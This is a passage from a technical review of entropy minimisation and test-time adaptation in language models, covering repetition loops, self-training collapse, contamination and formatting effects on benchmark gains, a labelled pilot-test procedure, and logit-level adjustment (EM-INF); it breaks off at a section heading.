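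Better training data and larger models have reduced repetition but not eliminated it. In *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models*, Zheng and Li (2026) had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, continue passages from the WikiText-2 collection of Wikipedia articles. Under greedy decoding, 35.84% of the four-token sequences were repeats. A decoding method that penalises generic predictions cut this to 20.43% without changing the model's weights. The same model, also with greedy decoding, solved 90.67% of the grade-school maths problems in their tests. How much a model repeats therefore depends heavily on the task, and open-ended continuation seems prone to repetition.

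Loops are common in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models problems from the AIME, an American high-school maths contest, and took 20 responses per problem at each temperature. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive units of text, appeared at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperature, and looping became rarer as the temperature rose. With greedy decoding, the rates were:

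| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, the model that OpenThinker3 learned from | 4% |

Most of the models looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3 looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. This matters for test-time adaptation because hard inputs are where people most want to adapt the model.

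Pipis and colleagues found that the next-token distribution looks fairly normal at the start of a loop. As the text repeats, the model becomes more and more confident of the next token, even though its weights don't change. Low entropy is therefore partly a result of looping, so a low reading during adaptation isn't enough to tell whether the low entropy or the loop came first.

Unadapted models, however, can become less certain as they generate text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) averaged entropy over 5,000 generated samples for each model and dataset, and found that entropy per token rises as generated text gets longer, but not as human text does. Larger models had this problem to a similar degree on two of the three datasets. Ordinary sampling thus tends to produce too much uncertainty, which may be one reason a little entropy minimisation helps, even though a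 lot does harm.

### Why models loop

*Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) describes single-token loops as a process in attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Once a token has appeared, attention makes it more relevant and so more likely to appear again, and each repetition strengthens the effect. This fits the growing confidence that Pipis and colleagues saw, but the paper offers this explanation mainly as background to a method for repairing collapsed models.

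Other explanations trace repetition to training. Pipis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models repeat more when their training text contains more repetition. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, argue instead that models overestimate the probability of repetition because they learn simple repetitive patterns faster than anything else. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) supports this explanation with experiments on artificial tasks. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, favoured repetition early in training even when the training sequences contained almost none. So the bias doesn't require repetitive training data, though such data may well strengthen it.

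Pipis and colleagues demonstrate two more specific mechanisms. They trained small transformers from scratch to walk through a graph from a start to a goal. At one junction, five paths lead onwards and only one is right. The walks in the training data take the right path with probability 0.7 and go back to the start with probability 0.3.

A model that can't distinguish the five paths divides the 0.7 probability between them, giving each path 0.14. Going back is easy to learn and keeps its probability of 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore goes back, arrives at the same junction and goes back again. The trained model behaved much like this, reaching the goal only 5.48% of the time with greedy decoding, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random.

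Entropy minimisation would strengthen this loop. If going back has probability 0.30 and each of five ways of moving forward has probability 0.14, the entropy is 1.74 nats and the threshold $e^{-H}$ is 0.18. Only going back is above the threshold, so a step of size 1 on the logits raises its probability from 0.30 to 0.34. The five ways of moving forward have a combined probability of 0.70, but the loss depends on their individual probabilities, so the step lowers all five.

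In the second mechanism, nothing is hard to learn. Each walk in the training data follows the five paths in random order, returning to the start after each wrong one, until it reaches the goal. The trained model gave the paths nearly equal probabilities, with small errors that persisted. Its top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Greedy decoding kept choosing the same wrong paths and succeeded 44% of the time, while sampling succeeded about 99% of the time. Sampling worked because the model was uncertain at the junction, and an entropy loss would remove that uncertainty.

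These models had about 85 million parameters and worked on an artificial task, but real reasoning models show similar behaviour. On one contest problem, OpenThinker3 kept restating a fact it had already established. When the larger QwQ-32B continued from just before the loop, also with greedy decoding, it made substantial progress.

### How sharpening lengthens a loop

Suppose a model is in a loop and leaves it with probability 0.1 at each step. The loop then lasts 10 steps on average, and the odds of staying are 9 to 1. Doubling all the differences between logits, which is equivalent to halving the temperature, squares these odds to 81 to 1. The chance of leaving falls to 1 in 82, and the average length rises to 82 steps. Tripling the differences cubes the original odds and raises the average length to 730 steps.

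| Odds of staying | Average length | Still looping after 100 steps | Entropy per step (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 10 steps | 0.003% | 0.33 |
| 81 to 1 | 82 steps | 29% | 0.066 |
| 729 to 1 | 730 steps | 87% | 0.010 |

The last two rows differ by less than 0.06 nats in entropy, yet the loop becomes nine times longer. Once entropy is low, a further drop that is barely visible on a graph can turn brief repetition into a loop that keeps the model from ever finishing its answer.

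This illustration assumes that the chance of leaving the loop stays constant, but the experiments on unadapted models suggest that it falls as the text repeats. If it started at 0.1 and halved with every step, the model would have an 81% chance of never leaving, even without adaptation. Real loops could therefore be much harder to escape than the table suggests.

The illustration also assumes that the model is more likely to stay in the loop than to leave it. Sharpening makes the more probable option even more probable, so it shortens the loop when leaving is more likely. For example, if the model leaves with probability 0.6, squaring the odds raises that to 0.69. This could be how adaptation fixed the looping speech transcript that Huang and colleagues reported.

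### Feedback from one update to the next

So far the model has been sharpened only once, but adaptation repeats the process. The model writes a text, the program updates the weights on it, and the updated model writes the next one. If updating on a looping text makes loops more likely, each round can increase repetition in the next.

How strongly entropy minimisation reinforces a loop depends on the loss. With teacher forcing, it sharpens each distribution along the text. For a choice between staying in the loop and leaving it, the push towards staying is $p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of staying. This is 0.20 at odds of 9 to 1, 0.05 at 81 to 1 and 0.009 at 729 to 1. The push is therefore strongest in new loops, which the model might still have left, and very weak in established ones.

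The policy-gradient term works on whole outputs. If a looping output has a lower entropy score than the others in its group, the update raises the probability of everything in it, including the words that led into the loop. The next group then contains more loops. Averaging entropy over length makes this more likely. Once every output in the group loops, their scores are nearly equal, so comparing them no longer moves the model away from looping.

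He and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a related reward, which a model earns when its answer matches the majority answer among its own samples. If each round of training ran to its optimum, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the model at the start of that round. Over many rounds, the probability of that answer approaches 1. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable. They extend the analysis to other confidence-based rewards, including entropy, but the result shows only that a model settles on its initial preferences, not that those preferences are loops.

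An experiment without an entropy loss shows the feedback most plainly. In *Collapse of Self-trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, write a text, trained it to make that text more likely, and repeated the cycle. The first text was an ordinary, rambling passage about business. By the hundredth update, the model was writing variations on one sentence about a "final" software release. When the run ended at update 133, the output was pure repetition. The loss on the model's own text had fallen almost to zero, while the loss on real text had risen.

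With exact sampling, updates like these cancel out on average. But Herel and Mikolov sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so each text came from a sharper distribution than the model's own, and training on it lowered the entropy a little further. This is probably a large part of why the model collapsed, though noise from single samples could have contributed, since they updated on one text at a time.

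Later work finds similar narrowing in newer models. In *No Model Required* (2026), six rounds of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on generated text made its phrasing repetitive and its word sequences less varied. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) followed models through nine generations of training on their own text. With truncated sampling, the number of different words in a fixed amount of text fell in every setting.

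One of those models, a small Qwen model, used a repetition penalty, which makes recently used tokens less likely during decoding. Its vocabulary still shrank, but it used the remaining words more evenly. Without the penalty, its vocabulary shrank and it used the remaining words less evenly. A repetition penalty can therefore hide part of the damage when only the output is examined.

For entropy itself, the most direct evidence comes from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They chose Qwen2.5-1.5B because it already gave a fair number of repetitive responses, and trained it on maths problems by reinforcement learning with low entropy as the only reward. The repetition got worse, and after a few updates the model wrote the same character whatever the prompt. That is the trivial minimum. (The printed formula for the reward has the wrong sign and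 would favour high entropy, but their description and the result both fit a reward for low entropy.)

This result supports the whole account, from existing repetition to complete collapse, in one model. But Zhao and colleagues don't report how often the repetition occurs. He and colleagues report "repetition collapse" under two entropy rewards, but they tracked only accuracy, entropy and response length. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *You only need 4 extra tokens*, state that naive entropy minimisation can cause repetition in language models, but they cite Holtzman and colleagues, who studied decoding from models with fixed weights.

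None of these studies measures repetition after each update while a program minimises entropy alone, so the step-by-step account is an inference from separate results on decoding, self-training and reinforcement learning. It could be tested with little compute by generating answers to a fixed set of prompts after each update, with fixed decoding settings, and plotting the number of repeated four-token sequences against entropy.

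*Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) tracked both entropy and repetition during ordinary reinforcement learning for agents and found the opposite pattern. Across 1,024 outputs from different points in training, duplicated sentences surged when entropy rose sharply. The paper's explanation is that a flatter distribution makes degenerate text more likely to be sampled, and if that text happens to earn a reward, the model learns to produce it. Repetition can therefore occur when entropy is high or rising, too.

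### Is the learning rate to blame?

A simpler explanation is that the updates were so large that they damaged the model, and that damaged language models produce loops. If so, any loss would do the same damage at the same learning rate.

Some evidence suggests that training settings contribute to the collapse. The GPT-2 model in Herel and Mikolov's experiment collapsed sooner when the learning rate was higher. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model with random rewards, which carry no information about entropy or correctness, and its output degenerated severely too. Their standard settings were evidently harsh enough to harm a model even without entropy minimisation.

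They also had trouble training larger models with a different confidence score, self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token distribution is from uniform. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the original settings collapsed at the start of training. Training became stable after they cut the learning rate to $10^{-6}$, simplified the prompt and sampled 16 responses per problem. Because they made all three changes together, the result doesn't show how much the learning rate contributed. Before the first update, the model was already answering a problem and then starting on an unrelated one, so training didn't cause all of the fault.

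But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because the choice of reward also makes a difference. Zhao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the entropy reward and with self-certainty, keeping all other settings identical, including the learning rate. Both runs reached a similar peak accuracy. With self-certainty, accuracy stayed near that peak, while with entropy it declined steadily and the responses grew longer.

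The amount of data matters too. He and colleagues trained a model with the majority-answer reward on between 32 and 16,384 problems, using the same batch size and 600 updates in every run. The model never collapsed in three repeated runs with 32 problems, but always did with 512. They attribute this to the model memorising particular answers from a small set without changing its general behaviour. They also varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples, and training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 updates. They didn't tune the learning rate, so it's unclear from these runs whether a much smaller one would have prevented collapse or just delayed it.

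Smaller steps probably only delay reaching the trivial minimum, because they follow the same gradient more slowly and don't change where the minimum is. A service that keeps its updates for thousands of inputs could still reach it. But the delay may be enough for a program that takes a few steps on each prompt and then restores the original weights.

A proper test would lower the learning rate and raise the number of updates in proportion, so that the model could move just as far in smaller steps. If the loops disappeared, large updates would be the main cause, but if they still appeared after about the same total movement, the main cause would be the loss. None of these studies ran this test for entropy minimisation.

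## Judging whether a model and a task are suitable

A slow, careful update can delay collapse, but it still makes the model's most likely output more likely. Entropy minimisation therefore suits a model and a task only if the model's most likely answer is usually right.

### Strengthening a 60% preference

Suppose a model faces 100 questions with two possible answers each, and always gives its favourite a probability of 0.60. Adaptation raises this to 0.99. The entropy per question falls from 0.67 to 0.06 nats, but the effect on accuracy depends on how many favourites are right:

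| Favourite is right on | Sampling, before | Sampling, after | Greedy decoding, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 questions | 54 right | 70 right | 70 right |
| 30 questions | 46 right | 30 right | 30 right |

In the first row, sampling initially answers 60% of the 70 questions and 40% of the other 30 correctly, for a total of 42 + 12 = 54. Greedy decoding gets 70 right without any adaptation. Sharpening each answer separately only makes sampling match greedy decoding, so a gain over sampling is little evidence that the adaptation was worth doing.

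With more than two candidate answers, sharpening can improve accuracy even when the model's favourite answer is usually wrong. It does so exactly when the favourite is right more often than a random sample from the model. For example, a model might give its favourite a probability of 0.60 on each of 100 questions and split the remaining 0.40 equally among four alternatives. If the favourite is correct on 30 questions and one of the alternatives is correct on the other 70, the model samples 25 right answers on average before sharpening and 30 after. However, it also gives 70 wrong answers with high confidence after sharpening.

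The most probable text can also lead to a different answer from the most probable one. Suppose five derivations with probability 0.12 each lead to the right answer, and one with probability 0.40 leads to a wrong answer. The right answer has a total probability of 60%, but an entropy step on the logits raises the probability of only the wrong derivation. In the graph example, the step likewise favoured going back rather than taking any of the five paths forward. When He and colleagues trained a model on single problems, the greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems where the lowest-entropy sample was usually right. It changed from right to wrong on one problem where that sample kept alternating between right and wrong.

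### Results on different models and tasks

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (May 2025), Agarwal and colleagues tested how much entropy minimisation can achieve without labels. For the two methods that change the model's weights, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with extra mathematical training, on 35,000 maths problems and Eurus-2-7B-SFT on 25,000 programming problems.

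The direct version writes one output per problem and lowers the entropies along it, as in teacher forcing. The reinforcement version writes four outputs per problem and rewards low entropy, with a small KL penalty. For comparison, Agarwal and colleagues ran two reinforcement methods with labels, GRPO and RLOO, which reward outputs whose answers are correct. The average scores, in per cent, were:

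| Training | Labels | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| GRPO | yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Direct entropy minimisation | no | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| Reinforcement, token-level entropy | no | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Reinforcement, sequence-level entropy | no | 41.6 | 26.4 |

In maths, direct minimisation came within two points of GRPO with about a thirteenth of the computation. In coding, it barely changed the average score, with a small gain on one benchmark and a small loss on the other. The reinforcement learning version did improve coding, so the task alone can't explain the weak result.

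Labels may have helped indirectly. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop each reinforcement learning run early. If that set had labels, they could have stopped near peak performance, which a live system without labels can't do.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direct version raised the average over the same five maths benchmarks only from 19.6 to 20.5. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the score fell from 22.4 to 18.8. RLOO, which used the correct answers, raised the average to 25.6, so the model could learn from the training problems but gained little from training on its own confidence.

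The last test was to predict whether a person would agree with a new statement, given other statements about that person. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% afterwards. A model's confidence on this task probably reflects what people in general tend to think, which is a poor guide to one individual.

These results fit the condition, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure how often the favourite was right in the cases that failed. The comparison between Qwen and Llama also doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because only the Llama model had instruction tuning (training to follow requests and hold a conversation). Later experiments suggest that instruction tuning alone can remove the benefit.

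### Had the model seen the test problems?

Another possible explanation for Qwen's gains is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in its training data. Sharpening would then help the model reproduce memorised answers.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used benchmark. The model completed the text of 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6% of the problems without seeing the end of the question. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model completed any problems from a May 2025 benchmark that was newer than both models.

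Setting these completion rates beside the gains from direct entropy minimisation gives a mixed picture:

| Benchmark | Problems completed word for word (Wu and colleagues) | Gain from direct minimisation (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | +23.4 points |
| AMC | 42.2% | +20.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | −1.2 |
| Minerva | 0.4% | +18.4 |

Memorisation could explain much of the gain on MATH-500 and on AMC, a school maths contest, but it can't easily explain the gain on Minerva unless the model had seen those problems in a form it couldn't recite.

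The dispute began with the finding that random rewards, which carry no information about correctness, also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, reports a gain of 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect and trained the same model on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which it couldn't have memorised. On these problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement.

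The experiments with random rewards didn't test an entropy reward, but the explanation for their results may also apply to one. GRPO limits how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so only the lower limit has any effect. Random rewards therefore tend to push confident tokens further up. If the memorised answer is the confident one, the model gets better at reciting it. An entropy loss sharpens the same tokens directly, so it could retrieve memorised answers in the same way. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis, that such rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall.

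Others dispute that contamination is the main cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that none of its training datasets appears among the published sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This doesn't settle the matter, because the evidence from Wu and colleagues concerns test problems, and a published list may be incomplete. A stronger reply is that random rewards have also improved some models outside the Qwen family, as *Checking the Checkers* reports. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, another open model, on the same outputs with the same random rewards, and the results still differed. Something about the model being trained must therefore matter, apart from which outputs happen to earn a reward. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

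Newer test problems give clearer evidence about entropy rewards. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested models on AIME 2026. With an entropy reward, Qwen3-8B improved from 9.2% to 34.2%, almost as high as the 36.2% it reached with labels. Contamination can't have produced that gain, because the contest was held after every model they used was released. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse from the start under every reward that didn't use labels.

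### Better answers or better presentation?

Much of the improvement in the same experiment seems to come from shorter outputs. A reward for brevity alone, which ignores confidence, took Qwen3-8B to 36.7%. The 34.2% came from summing entropy over the output, which also penalises length, while averaging entropy over tokens gave only 19.2%. Brevity probably helped because the untrained model often reached the length limit before finishing, in which case a higher limit might have helped as much as training.

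Answer format can have a similar effect. Scoring programs often look for the final answer inside a box command, so a model can raise its score simply by using the box more often. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, checked this for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500. They trained it with self-certainty, the reward for distributions far from uniform:

| Updates | Right answers in the right format | All right answers |
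|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

After 20 updates, the model gave 28 more right answers in the right format, but its total number of right answers hadn't risen. By the fortieth, it was getting fewer problems right. (The paper gives the last total as 235, but its own breakdown by format adds up to 261 right and 235 wrong.)

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured the format effect in published models trained with labels. Lyu scored the same outputs twice, first with scoring code from public projects and then with a program that accepts an answer stated anywhere in the text. On multiple-choice tests outside maths, 82% of the reported gain for four pairs of models disappeared under the second program. In one case, a gain of 30.6 points shrank to 9.8. On MATH-500 and another maths benchmark, the format effect was close to zero because the untrained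 models already boxed nearly all the answers that the second program could extract.

Formatting doesn't explain every gain in maths. How much it explains depends on how the untrained model presents its answers, which depends on the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, which wraps a question in the markers of a conversation, greatly lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model already had with greedy decoding and no template. A fair comparison therefore gives the unadapted model its best prompt.

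### Gains that turn into losses

Even a real gain may not last. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) studied why image classifiers first improve and then deteriorate under entropy minimisation. They tracked the embeddings, the lists of numbers a classifier uses to represent each image internally, over as many as 50,000 updates.

At first, the embeddings of corrupted test images form tighter clusters close to those of the clean training images, which makes them easier to classify. Later the clusters keep tightening but move away from those of the training images. The final layer still divides up the space according to the old positions, so accuracy falls. During this second phase, the changes in distance and accuracy had a correlation of −0.79. Entropy keeps falling throughout, so it doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall.

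Press and colleagues also adapted the classifier using only the images it initially got wrong. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they used all the images. This is consistent with the condition, even though the favourite was wrong on every image used for adaptation, because the gain was on other images, through the shared parameters. He and colleagues saw something similar in a language model. They trained it separately on six problems for which its lowest-entropy sample was mostly wrong, and it began to solve two problems it hadn't trained on.

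The condition therefore applies to the questions the model answers after an update, which may differ from the ones it learns from. If a method resets the model after each prompt, the update affects only that prompt, so the model's favourite answer to it has to be right.

*No Free Lunch* reports the same rise and fall for language models. Its experiments trained several models on 7,500 maths problems, with 128 problems per update, and tested them with greedy decoding. With token-level entropy as the reward, the scores on MATH-500 were:

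| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 54.0% | collapsed | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 72.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% | 70.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 61.9% | 52.4% | collapsed | – |

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues place the usual turning point at about 20 updates, but three models in this table peak at 40 or 60. The turning point also depends on the test. Qwen3-4B improved on MATH-500 up to update 60, while its score on the harder AIME 2025 rose from 50.0% to 61.5% and then fell to 38.5% over the same updates. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so these scores are noisy, but a pilot with only easy questions could miss such a decline.

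Their explanation is that the models go from too little confidence to too much. In one example, before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the right remainder for a polynomial division but kept rechecking it until it reached the length limit. After 40 updates, it gave the right answer and stopped. After 80, it added up the coefficients incorrectly and boxed the wrong result without checking. Over the same number of updates with the self-certainty reward, words such as "but", "wait" and "maybe" became over a third less frequent in its answers.

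The instruction-tuned model in the table lost accuracy from the start. To find out why, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues blended the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Blends that started with an entropy of 0.49 or more improved, while those at 0.44 or less barely improved. The researchers conclude that high initial entropy makes the method work.

He and colleagues disagree because, in their runs, the base models started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned versions but collapsed sooner. The two findings are compatible if high entropy leaves more room for an early gain but does not predict how long the gain will last. Neither finding supports using starting entropy alone to decide whether to adapt.

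He and colleagues propose a different predictor, the number of updates a model can be trained with the majority-answer reward before fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the correct answers. Across seven models this number ranged from 14 to 195, and the models with higher numbers also gained more from later training with labels. They describe the measure as needing no labels, although its definition compares each reward with the correct answer. The measure predicts the benefit of labelled training, so it can at most help to choose between models.

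Labels can still make a large difference. *RESTRAIN* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 32.1% over nine benchmarks before training, 35.2% after training with the majority-answer reward and 46.4% after training with labels. The near-equality that Agarwal and colleagues found in maths therefore does not hold for every model and test.

### A pilot test

Because results vary so much, anyone planning to adapt a model should first test the adaptation on a small labelled sample from the intended use. None of these studies gives a threshold for going ahead, so the numbers below are rules of thumb.

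1. **Collect about 300 questions with checked answers.** They should be recent and include hard ones. To look for contamination, cut some off at 60% of their length and see whether the model completes them word for word. Set 100 aside for choosing the settings and keep 200 for the test.
2. **Run the unmodified model.** For each question, generate one greedy answer and eight random samples, using the best available prompt and enough space to finish. Accept a correct answer wherever it appears in the text. Record each output's entropy with the same formula as the loss, and count loops and unfinished outputs separately, because a loop can have very low entropy.
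3. **Measure how well entropy separates right from wrong.** Pair every right greedy answer with every wrong one, and count how often the right one has the lower entropy. This fraction, known as the AUROC, is 0.5 if entropy carries no information and 1 if it separates them perfectly.
4. **Compare answers to the same question.** Check whether the lowest-entropy sample is right more often than the average sample.
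5. **Adapt the model and compare it with greedy decoding.** Choose the number of updates on the 100 questions, then test on the other 200. Use greedy decoding for both the adapted and the unmodified model.

The fourth step is necessary because a mix of easy and hard questions can by itself produce a high AUROC. If a model's most likely answer is right on 30 easy questions with low entropy and wrong on 70 hard ones with high entropy, the AUROC is 1. Sharpening would still raise the probability of the wrong answers to the 70 hard questions.

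An AUROC of 0.70 is a reasonable threshold for separating right answers from wrong ones. With 120 right and 80 wrong answers, the margin of error is about 0.07, so the low end of the range is still above chance. The greedy answer should also be right on more than half the questions, especially if confident errors would do serious harm, and the lowest-entropy sample should be right more often than the average sample.

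The final comparison depends only on the questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. Let $g$ be the number that only the adapted model gets right and $l$ the number that only the unmodified model gets right. Chance would rarely produce a difference between $g$ and $l$ larger than about $2\sqrt{g+l}$. If adaptation gains 18 questions and loses 6, the difference of 12 exceeds the limit of 9.8, and the net gain is 6 percentage points. If it gains 12 and loses 6, the difference of 6 is below the limit of 8.5, and the improvement could easily be luck.

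If the model fails any of these checks, greedy decoding without adaptation is the safer choice. A pass applies only to the kind of question and the number of updates tested, so a service that adapts for longer needs a longer pilot.

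## Choosing what may change: output scores, an added vector or weights

If the pilot test supports adaptation, the next step is to choose what the program may change. It can adjust the logits of one token at a time, add a few vectors to a network whose weights stay fixed, or update the weights themselves. This choice determines how much computation each update needs and how many answers a bad update can make worse.

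### Adjusting only the logits

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* calls its inference-time method EM-INF. It treats the logits at each position as free numbers and minimises

$$\max\big(H(p),\ \delta\big)$$

where $\delta$ is an entropy floor. For each new token, the program

1. runs the model once to get the logits,
2. takes 5 to 15 gradient steps on them,
3. samples a token from the adjusted distribution,
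4. discards the adjusted logits and moves on to the next position.

Below the floor the loss is constant, so its gradient is zero and positions where the model is already confident do not change. Without a floor, the method would end up close to greedy decoding. Agarwal and colleagues found that floors between 0.1 and 0.5 worked best.

EM-INF takes little compute because the gradient never passes through the network. Qwen2.5 has about 150,000 logits per position, compared with 7 billion weights in the model tested most. On AMC problems, EM-INF took about a third as long as self-consistency, which generates several answers and keeps the most common one. EM-INF needs access to all the logits, so it doesn't work with services that return only text.

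The most probable token stays first because its logit gains the most from every step. Greedy decoding therefore produces the same text with EM-INF as without it. The method changes the output only when the program samples, and it moves the samples towards the greedy answer.

### Logit steps and temperature

Lowering the temperature also moves samples towards the greedy answer, so Agarwal and colleagues used an adaptive temperature as a baseline. At each position, the program sets a target of about half the current entropy, but no lower than the floor. It then tries a temperature in the middle of a range, raises it if the entropy is too low or lowers it if the entropy is too high, and repeats until the entropy is close to the target.

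The two methods can reach the same entropy with different distributions. Here is an example with four tokens, comparing five logit steps of size 1 with a temperature chosen to match:

| Token | Before | After five logit steps | At temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.885 | 0.866 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.070 | 0.115 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.0000002 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.07 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

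Lowering the temperature multiplies all the gaps between logits by the same factor, so the least likely token loses the largest share of its probability. An entropy step on the logits hardly changes the logits of rare tokens. Token D keeps about a third of its probability under the logit steps, but its probability drops by a factor of about 60,000 under the lower temperature. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the probability that the logit steps leave on rare tokens could still produce an occasional odd word.

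A large enough logit step can also move a moderately probable token below a less probable one, which lowering the temperature cannot do. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this reordering helps on hard problems, where the model is uncertain and a different token might lead to better reasoning.

That explanation is doubtful if the program uses plain gradient descent. The proof behind it assumes an arbitrarily large step. As a function of log-probability, the push $p(\log p + H)$ never falls more steeply than $e^{-(H+2)}$, so two tokens can't change places in a step smaller than $e^{H+2}$, which is always more than 7. Steps that large also leave the reordered tokens with almost no probability. For example, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03, a step of size 25 moves the third token below the last two, but all three end up below 0.03%. Neither this bound nor the proof that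 the top token stays first covers optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each logit's gradient separately.

*Scalable Power Sampling* shows that sharpening a model's distribution over whole outputs is roughly equivalent to lowering the temperature at each token and multiplying each token's probability by a factor for the quality of what follows. EM-INF and adaptive temperature both leave that factor out, so they can favour a token that leads to a poor continuation.

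### Does logit adjustment improve answers?

Agarwal and colleagues tested both methods on three models. The maths scores below are averages over five benchmarks, and the coding scores come from 180 LeetCode problems, all in per cent:

| Model and task | No adjustment | Greedy | Adaptive temperature | EM-INF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, maths | 44.2 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, maths | 40.5 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
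| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, maths | 19.6 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, coding | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, coding | 47.2 | 46.1 | 49.4 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, coding | 10.6 | 12.8 | 17.2 | 14.4 |

Adaptive temperature beat EM-INF in four of the six rows. On 372 semiconductor physics problems, both methods improved all three models by 2.4 to 5.1 points.

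Some of these gains are hard to explain. Agarwal and colleagues sampled at a default temperature of 0.1, which is nearly greedy (it would give "all" a probability of 95% in the "So long and thanks for" example). On the 83 AMC problems, Llama got 15 right with no adjustment, 14 with greedy decoding and 21 with adaptive temperature. If adaptive temperature sharpened this sampler further, Llama should have got about 14 or 15 right, so luck probably accounts for part of the difference.

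The most prominent result comes from SciCode, a benchmark of programming tasks from scientific research. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved 4.6% of the main problems without adjustment, 7.6% with adaptive temperature and 10.7% with EM-INF. There are only 65 main problems, so it solved 3, 5 and 7 of them. Even if EM-INF kept all three original successes, its gain of four is no larger than the $2\sqrt{g+l} = 4$ that chance could produce, where $g$ and $l$ are the numbers of problems gained and lost. On the 288 subproblems, the model solved 28.8% with adaptive temperature, 27.1% with EM-INF and 25.4% without adjustment. With the 7-billion-parameter model, EM-INF solved one main problem and greedy decoding solved two.

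The paper also notes that 10.7% was higher than the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that had solved six main problems and 35.4% of the subproblems. This comparison is now only of historical interest.

EM-INF therefore looks more like a decoding setting than a way of adapting a model. It would be sensible to compare it first with the best fixed temperature found by a simple search.

### Loops are still possible

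EM-INF changes no parameters, so nothing carries over to the next input. This means that it can't cause drift across inputs, and one user's question can't affect another user's answer. But each chosen token still feeds into the next prediction, so a single answer can loop.

The floor limits how much EM-INF can lengthen a loop. In the earlier example, the model leaves a loop with probability 0.1 at each step, at an entropy of 0.33 nats. EM-INF doesn't change this probability if the floor is 0.5, but with a floor of 0.1 it can reduce it to about 0.02, which lengthens the average loop from 10 steps to 49. A high floor is safer for long answers, although the model can still get stuck in a loop as its own confidence grows.

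### Vectors in front of the prompt

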